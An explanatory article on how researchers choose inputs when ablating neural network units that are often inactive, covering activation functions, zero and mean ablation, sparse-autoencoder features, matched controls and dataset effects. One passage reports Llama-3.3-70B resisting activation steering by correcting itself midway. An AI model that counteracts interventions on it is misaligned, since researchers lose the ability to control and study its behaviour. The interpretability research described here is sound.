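# Choosing inputs for ablation tests of neural network units that are sometimes inactive

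## What an ablation test measures when a unit is inactive

In an ablation test, a researcher removes or overwrites one internal part of a trained neural network and measures how the network's output changes. The name comes from neuroscience, where experimenters damage a small region of an animal's brain and observe which abilities the animal loses. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use ablation to find out whether a part matters for a given behaviour.

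The result of an ablation test depends on the inputs used. Many units in a network are inactive on most inputs. Removing an inactive unit may change nothing, even if the network's behaviour depends on that unit staying inactive. Researchers disagree about which inputs make a fair test of such a unit.

### Units and activations

A neural network takes in numbers that encode an image or text, passes them through a series of layers, and outputs numbers that encode an answer. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight learned during training and adds up the products. It then applies a fixed activation function to this sum, called the pre-activation. The result is the neuron's activation, which later layers take as an input.

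Researchers also intervene on parts other than single neurons, such as attention heads and learned features. A *unit* is any part that a researcher can overwrite separately from the rest, and its *activation* is the value it takes on a given input.

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) disabled one neuron at a time in a network that classified images of handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. The network had 20 neurons in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. Disabling neuron 12 reduced accuracy on the 10,000 test images by 44.5 percentage points, while disabling neuron 6 reduced it by 1.4. Disabling neuron 19 reduced accuracy by 11.6 points, and the drop was mainly on images of the digit 1. Neuron 19 would have looked far less important if the same network had been tested on a set with no images of that digit.

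### What counts as inactive

The simplest common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). An inactive ReLU neuron has an activation of exactly zero, so identifying one doesn't require a threshold. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) counts a neuron as active only when its value is strictly positive. It reports that in T5-Base, an older language model, an average of 3.0% of neurons were active on any one input to a layer. In the first layer of a trained T5 model, every neuron was active at least once over about 410,000 tokens of text, but about 93.5% were active less than a tenth of the time, and the least active neuron was active on only about four tokens.

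Most current language models use smoother curves than the ReLU. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) defined the GELU as z multiplied by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The similar SiLU, also known as Swish, is z / (1 + e^(−z)). Both curves are close to the ReLU when z is far from zero, but they dip slightly below zero when z is negative. The SiLU's lowest value is about −0.28, at z ≈ −1.28, according to *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) confirms that the SiLU is below zero for every negative z and tends towards zero as z goes to minus infinity. A neuron that uses either curve is therefore almost never exactly off, though it can be very close. At z = −10, for example, the SiLU's output is about −0.0005.

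Gated neurons, which the Llama and Gemma families use, can be active even when their activation or gate is negative. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes the activation as SiLU(gate) × linear, where gate and linear are sums with separate weights. When the gate is open and the linear sum is strongly negative, the activation is strongly negative, and the neuron subtracts its usual contribution instead of adding it. A neuron with a negative gate can also be active. For example, if SiLU(gate) is at its minimum of about −0.28 and the linear sum is −10, the activation is +2.8.

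A neuron's output when its pre-activation is negative can matter a great deal to a model. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on neurons whose pre-activations have a distribution far from a bell curve. The experiment set every negative pre-activation in these neurons to zero and left the positive ones unchanged. In effect, this ablates the neurons only on inputs where a ReLU neuron would be inactive. Treating 2% of the neurons this way doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text), and treating 1% sharply lowered scores on grammar tests. The same treatment did far less damage to randomly chosen neurons, so the finding concerns a small group, and the sign of the pre-activation does not show which neurons belong to it.

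For all these activation functions, a researcher has to choose a threshold for "close enough to zero", and the share of units counted as inactive depends on that choice. A statement that a unit was inactive on some input therefore means little without the threshold. *Sparsing Law* (2024) found that even in a ReLU model, a measure that also counts weakly contributing neurons as inactive cut the share of active neurons by 61% relative to a threshold of zero.

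Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express a layer through a much larger set of units, called sparse features, designed so that only a few are active at once. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the layer's activations, while a transcoder re-expresses its whole computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nearly all such features are at zero on any given prompt, so the question of what to do with inactive units comes up for almost every one of them.

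An attention head moves information between positions in a text. At each position, it assigns weights to the tokens (the words or pieces of words that the model reads) and outputs the weighted average of their "value" vectors, which it computes for each token. This output is the head's activation, so the head is "off" when the output vector is close to zero. The weights must sum to 1, so the head turns off by putting nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Researchers call this token an attention sink, and it is very often the first token of the text.

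Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways of scoring a head as inactive across 14 models. They reclassified the heads on every run and zeroed those that scored below the threshold. On average, they could zero more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models, within 1% of the original. The scores that worked best used the length of the head's output vector, for instance relative to the average in its layer. Looking only for a first-token sink missed inactive heads amounting to more than 7%. They also describe an earlier test on Llama-2-7B in which zeroing a head could change the loss on GitHub code but not on Wikipedia text.

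### In a language model, an input is a prompt and a position

A language model computes a separate activation for every unit at every token, so whether a unit was active depends on which tokens are considered. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) uses three counts: neurons that are nonzero at a given token, anywhere in a sequence, and anywhere in a batch of sequences. The count for a single token can be far lower than the count for a whole sequence. For example, if a neuron fired on 3% of tokens, independently at each one, it would fire at least once in about 95% of 100-token prompts. Real firing is not independent across tokens, so this example gives only a rough idea of the gap.

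An ablation test can mislead if it zeroes a unit at a token where the unit is inactive, as an example from Lindsey and colleagues shows. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet with the word "rabbit". Features for candidate rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", were active at the line break before the second line and at no later token. When the researchers suppressed those features and injected one for "green", the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break. Zeroing the "rabbit" feature at the end of the line, where the word appears, would have had no effect because the feature was already inactive there.

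Published procedures differ in which token positions they ablate. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) sets neurons to zero at every position except the first, which serves as the attention sink, while *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) sets them to zero only at the last token. Ablating only the last token misses the contribution of a neuron that is active early in the prompt but inactive at the end.

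### One formula for ablation and patching

Choose a number that summarises the output, such as the probability of a certain word or the score on a benchmark. Write f(x, v) for that number when the network runs on input x with the unit's activation held at v, and write a(x) for the activation the unit takes when left alone. If r is the replacement value, the causal effect of the unit on input x is

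effect(x) = f(x, r) − f(x, a(x))

that is, the output with the activation replaced, minus the original output. The common kinds of ablation differ only in r. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set most of them out in nearly this notation.

| Intervention | Replacement value r |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | the unit's average activation over a set of inputs |
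| Resample ablation | the unit's activation on another input, drawn at random |
| Optimal ablation | the constant that disturbs the network's predictions least on average |
| Activation patching | the unit's activation on another input that the researcher has chosen |

Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all put in a value that carries no information about x. Activation patching is more targeted, because the researcher chooses the other input with x in mind. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. It starts with two prompts that differ in one fact, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one unit overwritten by its saved value, and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome".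 The researcher repeats this for the other units. A unit that responds only to the sentence being in English has much the same activation on both prompts, so patching it has little effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda think mean ablation is slightly more principled than zero ablation, because an activation of zero has "no special meaning". That is fair for gated neurons and attention heads, but less so for ReLU neurons and sparse features, which are usually zero. The choice of r matters because a replacement can do harm in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers were using. Spoofing gives those layers false information, so that the network treats x as some other input or ends up in an off-distribution state, a combination of activations that no ordinary input produces.

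A negative effect means that the unit was helping if the output measure is accuracy, but hurting if it is loss. Ablating a unit can also improve performance. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed between five and ten attention heads that they had linked to reasoning. The score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 30.0 to 26.6 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, but the score of a sister model with 7 billion parameters rose from 40.0 to 53.3. The rise amounts to only four of the competition's 30 problems, so it is weak evidence that the heads were hurting the larger model.

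### Splitting the average effect

Researchers rarely care about one input, so they average the effect over a test distribution, meaning a set of inputs with their frequencies. Let p be the share of those inputs on which the unit is active. Then

average effect = p × (mean effect where the unit is active) + (1 − p) × (mean effect where the unit is inactive)

This holds for any quantity averaged over two groups, but the inactive term behaves in a way specific to ablation. Suppose a researcher applies zero ablation to a ReLU neuron. Wherever the neuron is inactive, a(x) = 0 and the replacement value is also 0. The network therefore performs the same calculation twice, and the effect is f(x, 0) − f(x, 0) = 0.

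So the inactive term is exactly zero for every unit, including one that all later layers ignore and one whose inactivity determines the model's answer. Because the researcher can know this result before running the experiment, it is no evidence about what the unit does. In a language model, this requires the unit to be inactive at every token where the researcher ablates it.

If ablating an inactive unit has no effect, the average effect is p times the mean effect on inputs where the unit is active, where p is the fraction of inputs that activate it. A neuron that is active on 1% of inputs and shifts the output by 5 on those inputs has an average effect of 0.05, the same as a neuron that is always active and shifts the output by 0.05.

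With other units or replacement values, the inactive term is no longer exactly zero. Zero ablation slightly changes the activation of an inactive GELU neuron, which usually matters little for one neuron but can add up when a researcher ablates many together. Mean ablation makes a ReLU neuron slightly active on inputs where it was inactive, because the mean activation of a ReLU neuron that is sometimes active is above zero.

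Sandoval-Segura and colleagues selected attention heads whose output was already close to zero and replaced that output with zero. They wanted to learn whether these heads were adding much on those inputs, and because accuracy held up, there is good evidence that they weren't. The test doesn't show how the heads would have affected the answers if they had been active.

### A toy network that declines to answer

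A network of two lines makes the problem concrete. It receives questions about people and should answer when it knows the name and decline when it does not. Let k = 1 for a known name and k = 0 for an unknown one. A single "decline" unit has the activation

D = ReLU(1 − 2k)

and the output is

y = 1 − 3D

The network answers when y is positive and declines otherwise. In the test distribution, 90% of inputs have known names.

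On an unknown name, the decline unit receives 1, so D = 1 and y = −2, and the network declines. On a known name, the unit receives −1, which the ReLU turns into D = 0, so y = 1 and the network answers. The table gives the results of overwriting D with 0 and with 1.

| Input | Share of inputs | D | y | Change in y when D is set to 0 | Change in y when D is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known name | 90% | 0 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
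| Unknown name | 10% | 1 | −2 | +3 | 0 |

Zero ablation changes nothing on known names. On unknown names it raises y by 3, from −2 to 1, and the network answers questions it should decline. With unknown names on 10% of the inputs, the average effect is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.3. This average depends on the test distribution as well as the network. If only half the inputs had known names, it would be 1.5.

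Setting D to 1 on a known name, which is the same as patching in its activation from an unknown name, lowers y by 3 and makes the network decline instead of answer. The network answers questions about known names only because D is off. Zero ablation on these inputs measures an effect of 0, as it would for a unit with no connection to y.

D encodes an absence, in the terminology of *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026), because the presence of a concept, here a known name, lowers its activation. In the paper's construction, such a neuron combines a source of positive drive with a negative connection from the concept. In D, these are the 1 and the −2k. The paper shows that image classifiers use such neurons, for example to tell an Irish setter from other dogs partly by the absence of the other breeds' snouts. It also points out that a ReLU hides the difference between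 a neuron that has been suppressed and one that nothing has excited. D's pre-activation of −1 on a known name clearly shows suppression, but its activation is 0.

Claude 3.5 Haiku has a counterpart to the toy network. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features in the model that are on by default when a user asks the assistant something. Features for known people and known answers suppress them. When asked which sport was played by Michael Batkin, a name that sounds invented, the model apologised and said it could not answer. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features on that prompt, the model named a sport seemingly at random. *Do I Know This Entity?* had earlier reported directions inside language models that indicate whether the model recognises a person or a film. Steering along these directions could make a model refuse questions about known entities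 or invent facts about unknown ones.

The real circuit is more complicated than two lines of arithmetic. On a question about Michael Jordan, some of the "can't answer" features were weaker but still partly active. Turning on the related "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse, and the interventions that did work often had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations.

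Researchers choose inputs for ablation tests in four ways. Some test a unit on inputs where it is active, because there is no activation to remove elsewhere. Others test it on the whole range of inputs at their natural frequencies, reasoning that a unit's importance depends partly on how often it is active. Some prefer contrastive pairs, two inputs that differ in one respect, with the unit active on one and inactive on the other. They copy the unit's activation from one input to the other. Others intervene on many inputs without selecting them by activation, then study those on which the output changes most.

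## The case for testing where the unit is active

Removing a unit can reveal its contribution only on inputs where it contributes something. Researchers who take this view first run the model normally to find inputs where the unit is active, then ablate it on those inputs. Work on sparse features usually uses this method.

A score of zero from ablating an inactive unit is easy to mistake for a finding. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a test that matched 22 known features to units in a sparse autoencoder and then ablated each matched unit. In a degraded version of the autoencoder, 17 of the 22 ablations scored exactly zero because none of those 17 units was active on any of 500 samples that contained its feature. These ablations removed nothing, so they gave no information about how much the units mattered when active.

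### Rare units and random inputs

Suppose a feature is active on 1 token in 10,000 and changes the loss, the model's error in predicting the next token, by 0.5 each time. Its average effect over all tokens is 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005, which is easy to dismiss as noise.

Random sampling makes the problem worse. The chance that 1,000 random tokens all miss the feature is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%, and the estimated effect is then zero. If one of the tokens does activate the feature, the estimate is 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.0005, which is ten times too high. A researcher needs about 30,000 random tokens for a 95% chance of sampling at least one that activates the feature, and about a million to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the average effect. Roughly 999,900 of those million ablations would have no effect because the feature is inactive on those tokens.

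The researcher can skip the tokens where the feature is inactive. A single ordinary run gives the activation of every feature at every token, so finding how often and where a feature fires takes little compute. The researcher can then ablate the feature on 100 of the tokens where it fired to estimate its mean effect when active, and multiply that by the firing rate to estimate the average over all tokens. With zero ablation, skipping the inactive tokens introduces no bias, because setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. This method also shows separately how often the feature is active and how large its effect is when it is, which the average combines into one number.

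Firing rates this low are common. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran 10 million tokens through Google's Gemma 2 9B and a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features. On average, 30% of the features in a layer were active on no more than 200 of those tokens, or 1 in 50,000, and 15% were never active. On text closer to the autoencoder's training data, those shares fell to 15% and 1%. A feature that is never active on one dataset may therefore be active on another.

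### Why zero suits sparse features

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers generally do not consider zero ablation principled, but makes an exception for units whose default value is zero, such as sparse autoencoder features. Such a feature is zero on nearly every input, so the later layers routinely work without it.

Removing a sparse feature also has an exact meaning. The autoencoder rewrites a layer's activation h as a sum: each active feature contributes its activation aᵢ times a fixed direction dᵢ, and an error term covers whatever the features miss. Ablating feature i replaces h with

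h − aᵢdᵢ

and leaves the rest of the sum alone, including the error term. A value of zero is ordinary only for that one feature, though. Zeroing a feature for French in the middle of a French sentence, while dozens of related features stay on, may still produce an off-distribution state.

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied this procedure in six language models to features that respond to a single word and its variants. They ran 4,096 passages of 128 tokens through each model, ablated each feature at the positions where it was active, and averaged the change in the word's logit (the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts scores to probabilities). In 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer, the ablations lowered the logit significantly more than ablations of comparison features did.

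They left out any feature with fewer than five active positions. Over about 524,000 tokens, this excludes features that fire less than about once per 105,000 tokens. Other studies have similar cut-offs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) requires a feature to be active on at least eight selection images and eight scoring images. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026), 14 of the 71 features selected on one set of texts were dropped because they were never active in the evaluation set. The results of such studies cover only features that were active often enough to be tested.

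### Which active inputs to use

A researcher who has a list of inputs that activate a unit can test only those with the highest activations, draw at random from the whole list, or divide the list into bands of activation strength and draw the same number from each.

These choices can produce very different estimates. Suppose a feature is weakly active on 90% of its active inputs, where ablating it changes the loss by 0.1, and strongly active on the other 10%, where ablating it changes the loss by 2. Its mean effect when active is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.29. Testing only the strongest inputs gives 2, about seven times too high. Random draws give 0.29 on average, but a small sample may contain few strong inputs or none. Drawing equally from the two bands covers both, but the unweighted average is 1.05. The researcher therefore has to weight each band by its share of the active inputs. Deciles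 or quartiles don't need weighting because each band holds the same number of inputs.

Paulo and colleagues compared the same three options for a related task, in which a language model writes a description of a feature from examples. With only the top examples, the descriptions were concise and specific but missed the rest of the feature's range. Random examples gave broader coverage but sometimes captured the strongest cases less well, and equal draws from deciles could make the descriptions too vague to be useful. Vagueness is a weaker objection to bands in an ablation study, which can report each band separately instead of compressing everything into one phrase. Cho and colleagues split their features into quartiles by activation strength and found that even the weakest quartile did more damage than its controls, which a test on the strongest alone could not have shown.

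The highest activations also produce the largest edits, since ablation subtracts aᵢdᵢ. The share of a neuron's total effect that comes from its top inputs varies, and a large edit does not guarantee a large effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that ranked first on activation evidence barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the feature that ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, with an edit a quarter of the size. They chose this example afterwards as an illustration, so it shows only that a larger edit can have a smaller effect.

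### One token or all of them

Many studies of sparse features measure the effect only at the token where the feature is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, shows how much the choice of token matters. In his tests, a feature from a publicly released autoencoder was typically active at about 103 positions, so the top token was only one of many places to measure. He also trained six autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B from the same starting point, so that each numbered feature began the same in all six. After training, any two of them agreed on a feature's top token only 13.9% of the time.

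This makes comparisons between autoencoders unreliable. When Noël measured each autoencoder at its own top tokens, differences between autoencoders on particular features made up 7.6% of the variance in effects. When he measured all six at shared tokens, that share fell to about zero. In a second model, Gemma-3-1B, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, though a different rule for choosing the shared tokens left it at 6.3%. In a separate breakdown on a small set of texts, 67.4% of the variance came from differences between positions for the same feature in the same autoencoder. Activation strength and place in the text explained almost none of this variance. Both models belong to the Gemma family, and each feature was tested only at positions where it was among its most active, so the result may not hold for other models or for weakly active tokens.

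Averaging over many active positions, as Cho and colleagues did, keeps the result from depending on one token. Guo and colleagues instead used a single run in which they zeroed each feature at every position except the first. This measures something slightly different, the feature's combined contribution across those positions. If a feature is active on ten tokens and is removed from only one, later layers may recover the same information from the other nine. Leaving out the first token makes sense because autoencoders often reconstruct it badly. In Noël's data, including it lowered one autoencoder's explained variance from 0.863 to −3.5, where 1 is perfect.

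### Matched control units

Ablating almost any active unit disturbs a model a little, so researchers compare the target with control units that have a similar firing rate. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses such controls in a study of steering, which means adding a fixed direction to a model's activations to push its output one way. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes resists steering by correcting itself midway. Ablating 26 features linked to self-correction reduced the rate of resistance from 3.8% to 2.8%. The controls were three sets of 26 random features, matched on how often they were active and on their mean activation when active. Ablating them on the same prompts and random seeds gave a rate of 4.2%, a rise within the margin of error. The drop therefore seems specific to the self-correction features, though it is only one percentage point.

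Close matches in firing rate can be hard to find. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) ranks the features in each autoencoder by firing rate and pairs each target with the nearest unused control if their ranks are close enough. Before matching, the two groups' firing rates differed by 0.715 standard deviations. Limiting the gap in rank to 5 percentile points cut this difference to 0.034 but kept only 55.2% of the possible pairs. A limit of 20 points kept 86.2% and left a difference of 0.165. Features matched on firing rate can also respond to very different things. For example, a feature for commas and a feature for chemistry can fire equally often.

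Matching a control feature to the target by firing frequency has a weakness when researchers select inputs that activate the target. Two unrelated features that each fire on 1 token in 10,000 will rarely fire on the same token, so the control will be at zero on nearly all the selected inputs. Ablating it there will change nothing, and the target will show a larger effect simply because it is active.

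Two studies avoid this problem in different ways. Cho and colleagues chose controls with mean activations within a factor of two of the target's, and counted only positions where a feature was active. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used a control that was active at the same position as the target and contributed an equally large vector. They took the prompt on which each target was most active and measured the change in the logit of a word associated with the feature. Across tests on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the target had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for targets and from 0.02 to 0.13 for controls. This gap is convincing, but it was measured only at each target's peak activation on a single prompt.

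Controls should also match the target in edit size. Noël compared an autoencoder's rarest features with equally rare features from an untrained one. The trained features had about 0.68 times the raw effect of the untrained ones, but about 1.69 times the effect per unit of edit size. Both differences were statistically significant, so dividing by edit size reversed the conclusion.

### A label that holds only over part of the range

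Researchers who also use the strongest inputs to name a feature run a further risk that the label may not predict what the feature does at other strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested this in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They added each feature's direction to every token at strengths scaled to the size of each model's activations, up to ±1,000 for Qwen3-1.7B, ±400 for Gemma-2-2B and ±10 for Llama-3.1-8B. They also steered several features together and compared them with random directions. They call the full set of combinations a steering grid.

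One Qwen feature had the label "AI self-disclaimer", because it was most active when the model said things like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the label described what the feature causes, subtracting the feature should reduce disclaimers and adding it should not. On questions such as "Are you sentient?", with 96 answers at each strength, disclaimers became rarer in both directions:

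| Steering strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

At +500 the model switched to a contemplative voice and wrote about pondering the nature of thought. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes an activation range, not a causal axis. The Qwen evidence is weak, because only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering. The Gemma evidence is clearer. Steering a similar feature at −200 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%. The text was about as varied as normal.

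Steering three Qwen features together at −500 instead filled recipes and other answers with meaningless placeholder codes in 7 of 72 cases. At strengths that distorted the model's activations about as much, one feature alone did this in 1 of 90 cases and random directions did it in 6 of 2,400. On Llama, random directions did less damage than features at similar strengths, but subtracting one feature did roughly as much damage as subtracting three together.

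How often labels fail in this way is unknown. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested two other Qwen features closely. One produced more philosophical vocabulary as the strength rose, dropping slightly at the highest strengths, but never switched to another style. The other seemed to switch only because its output had broken down. They found no further clear case in a screen of 50 Qwen features, but they had little chance of finding one because Qwen's text was already repetitive at the strengths that changed its style. The labels also came from the study's own prompts rather than a broad collection of text.

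The study is stronger evidence against naming features from their strongest inputs than against ablating them on those inputs. Zero ablation removes only what a feature is contributing at a token. Steering at −200 subtracts the same large amount at every token, including those where the feature is inactive and ablation would do nothing. The "we" voice on Gemma appeared under this steering, which ablation cannot reproduce. An effect measured on active inputs can therefore be accurate even if the feature's name is wrong, as long as the researcher doesn't treat the effect as proof of the name.

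### When silence matters

The main objection to this view is that testing only on inputs that activate a unit excludes every case in which its being off matters. In the toy network from the previous section, such a test would leave out the known names, which the network answers only because the decline unit is off.

Some automated methods build in the same exclusion. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B match a verb to its subject. When they had only one sentence, they multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. A neuron with zero activation therefore scores zero, whatever its gradient. When they had a pair to compare, such as "The parents" and "The parent", they used the difference between the neuron's activations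 on the two sentences instead of its activation on one. A neuron that is inactive on the first sentence but active on the second can then score highly.

Defenders of active-only testing can reply that the objection concerns a different kind of claim, such as "the model answers because this feature is off," which might be made about a feature that a known name suppresses. That claim is about what would happen if the feature came on, so testing it requires switching the feature on. Adding inputs where the feature is inactive to a zero-ablation test would not help, since they always score zero. Active inputs are the right place to test claims about what the feature contributes, such as "this feature raises the probability of a refusal when it is active."

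The reply works only if researchers keep to the first kind of claim. A strong effect on active inputs supports a claim about those inputs. If a feature is silent throughout a task, a zero-ablation test cannot show that it is irrelevant to the task, and a method that drops silent features does not test them.

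## The case for testing on the whole range of inputs

A test on active inputs measures what a unit contributes when it is active. But researchers often want to know how much the unit matters for a task, such as writing code or predicting the next word of ordinary text. On this view, a unit is important only for some task or population of inputs. The researcher should therefore choose the population first and then draw inputs from it at random, without looking at the unit's activation on them.

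### Importance on a subtask

Li and Janson turn this idea into a definition. They call the population a subtask, D, meaning a distribution of inputs that a person has put together to capture one aspect of a model's behaviour. The importance of a unit on D is

Δ = P(ablated model) − P(full model)

where P is a model's average loss over D, with the full model's own predictions serving as the correct answers. The full model agrees with itself, so for many losses the second term is zero. Δ is then the average distance between the ablated model's predictions and the original ones.

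Measuring distance from the original predictions keeps opposite effects from cancelling. Suppose a researcher applies resample ablation to the decline unit in the toy network, where 90% of inputs have known names. On a known name, the replacement value is 1 in 10% of cases, which lowers y by 3, so the mean effect is −0.3. On an unknown name, the replacement value is 0 in 90% of cases, which raises y by 3, so the mean effect is +2.7. The average effect over all inputs is 0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.1 × 2.7 = 0, even though this unit determines whether the network answers. If the researcher counts changed decisions instead, the ablation changes 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of them.

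Using the same inputs for every unit makes the scores comparable. Suppose a feature for quotation marks is active on 5% of tokens, and ablating it there changes the loss by 0.02. A feature for chess openings is active on 1 token in 100,000, and ablating it there changes the loss by 0.5. When each feature is tested only on inputs where it is active, the chess feature scores 25 times higher. Averaged over all tokens, the effects are 0.001 for the quotation feature and 0.000005 for the chess feature, so the quotation feature scores 200 times higher. An engineer who wants to shrink the model with the least damage needs the average over all tokens.

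Multiplying a unit's average effect on the inputs that activate it by its firing rate can give the same average as testing on the whole range of inputs. But the firing rate depends on the population of inputs, so the researcher still has to choose a population. With mean ablation or GELU neurons, the researcher also has to test inputs that leave the unit inactive to measure the whole effect.

Choosing inputs by activation can also introduce selection bias. The inputs that most activate a feature for legal language are mostly legal documents. If the model is less certain about legal documents than about other text, ablating almost any unit may do more damage there, and the feature will look more important than it is. Ablating control units on the same inputs can correct for much of this bias. Random sampling avoids it and doesn't require a threshold for "active".

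### The choice of distribution can decide the answer

Researchers who sample at random must still choose D, and that choice can matter a lot. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) studied head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B (counting from zero), the head from the earlier example whose ablation affected code but not prose. They found that the head is an attention sink on Wikipedia text, where it adds very little to the model's computation, but attends to other tokens and is active on code from GitHub.

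When one attention head's value states were set to zero at every position, so that the head contributed nothing, the model's cross-entropy loss rose substantially on GitHub text but barely changed on Wikipedia text. A researcher who tested only Wikipedia samples would have concluded that the head was unimportant.

A single average over both sources would be misleading in a different way. Suppose ablating the unit raises the loss by L on code and not at all on prose. The average increase is then L times the share of code in the test set. Guo, Pai and colleagues estimate that code made up at most 8% of Llama 2's training text and about 17% of Llama 3.1's. A test set with 8% code would give an average of 0.08L, and one with 17% would give 0.17L. Each average is correct for its mix, but neither is close to the effect on code or on prose.

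In the same layer, head 28 is more active on Wikipedia than on GitHub, the reverse of head 25, and head 20 shows no visible difference. Changing the test set might therefore reverse the ranking of heads 25 and 28. However, the evidence for head 28 is its attention pattern, and a head can be active without having much effect on the output.

A unit can also matter at some positions in a text and not at others. Guo, Pai and colleagues trained a one-layer model on artificial sequences of characters. When the current character was a "t", an "e" or a space, the model had to copy the character just before it. Otherwise, the next character depended only on the current one. Zeroing the attention head made the copying worse than random guessing but left the other predictions unaffected. The head's average importance in this model therefore depends on how common those three characters are.

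The input distribution can also affect the result through the replacement value, which mean, resample and optimal ablation all derive from a set of inputs. Li and Janson use prompts that stop just before a name. In one of them, Mary and John visit a store, Mary hands over an apple, and the model should name John as the person who receives it. A unit that indicates that a name comes next would have about the same activation on all such prompts, so replacing that activation with its mean over those prompts would change almost nothing. Replacing it with its mean over general web text could remove the signal and damage the answer. The unit would then look important, even though the test prompts were the same.

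### A neuron's apparent meaning can change with the dataset

In an earlier study, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found a similar problem with naming units. They collected the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and bags.

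Each set of sentences looked coherent, so a researcher with only one dataset could have confidently named the neuron. Across four datasets, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They also tested random directions in the model's activation space, which have no special role in the network. Two annotators agreed there was a pattern in 82% of the top sets for random directions and 80% of those for neurons, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. A coherent set of top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a neuron to represent their shared theme.

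The illusion arises partly because each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and nearby sentences tend to be similar. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to share a theme, but that theme depends on the dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing interpretations on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and checked that each neuron's top prompts came from at least two of them. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum in only one kind of text.

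### Results vary when researchers resample or reword the inputs

Even within one narrow task, a unit's effect varies from input to input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured the exact effect of patching each connection between components of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half its mean. At that level of variation, averaging over 100 independent inputs would give a standard error of about 5% of the mean. With a faster method that estimates effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

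Researchers often use such scores to select a circuit, a small set of connections that accounts for a behaviour. Méloux and colleagues tested how stable these circuits are by resampling each dataset 100 times with replacement and selecting a circuit from each sample. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. At that level, two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14.

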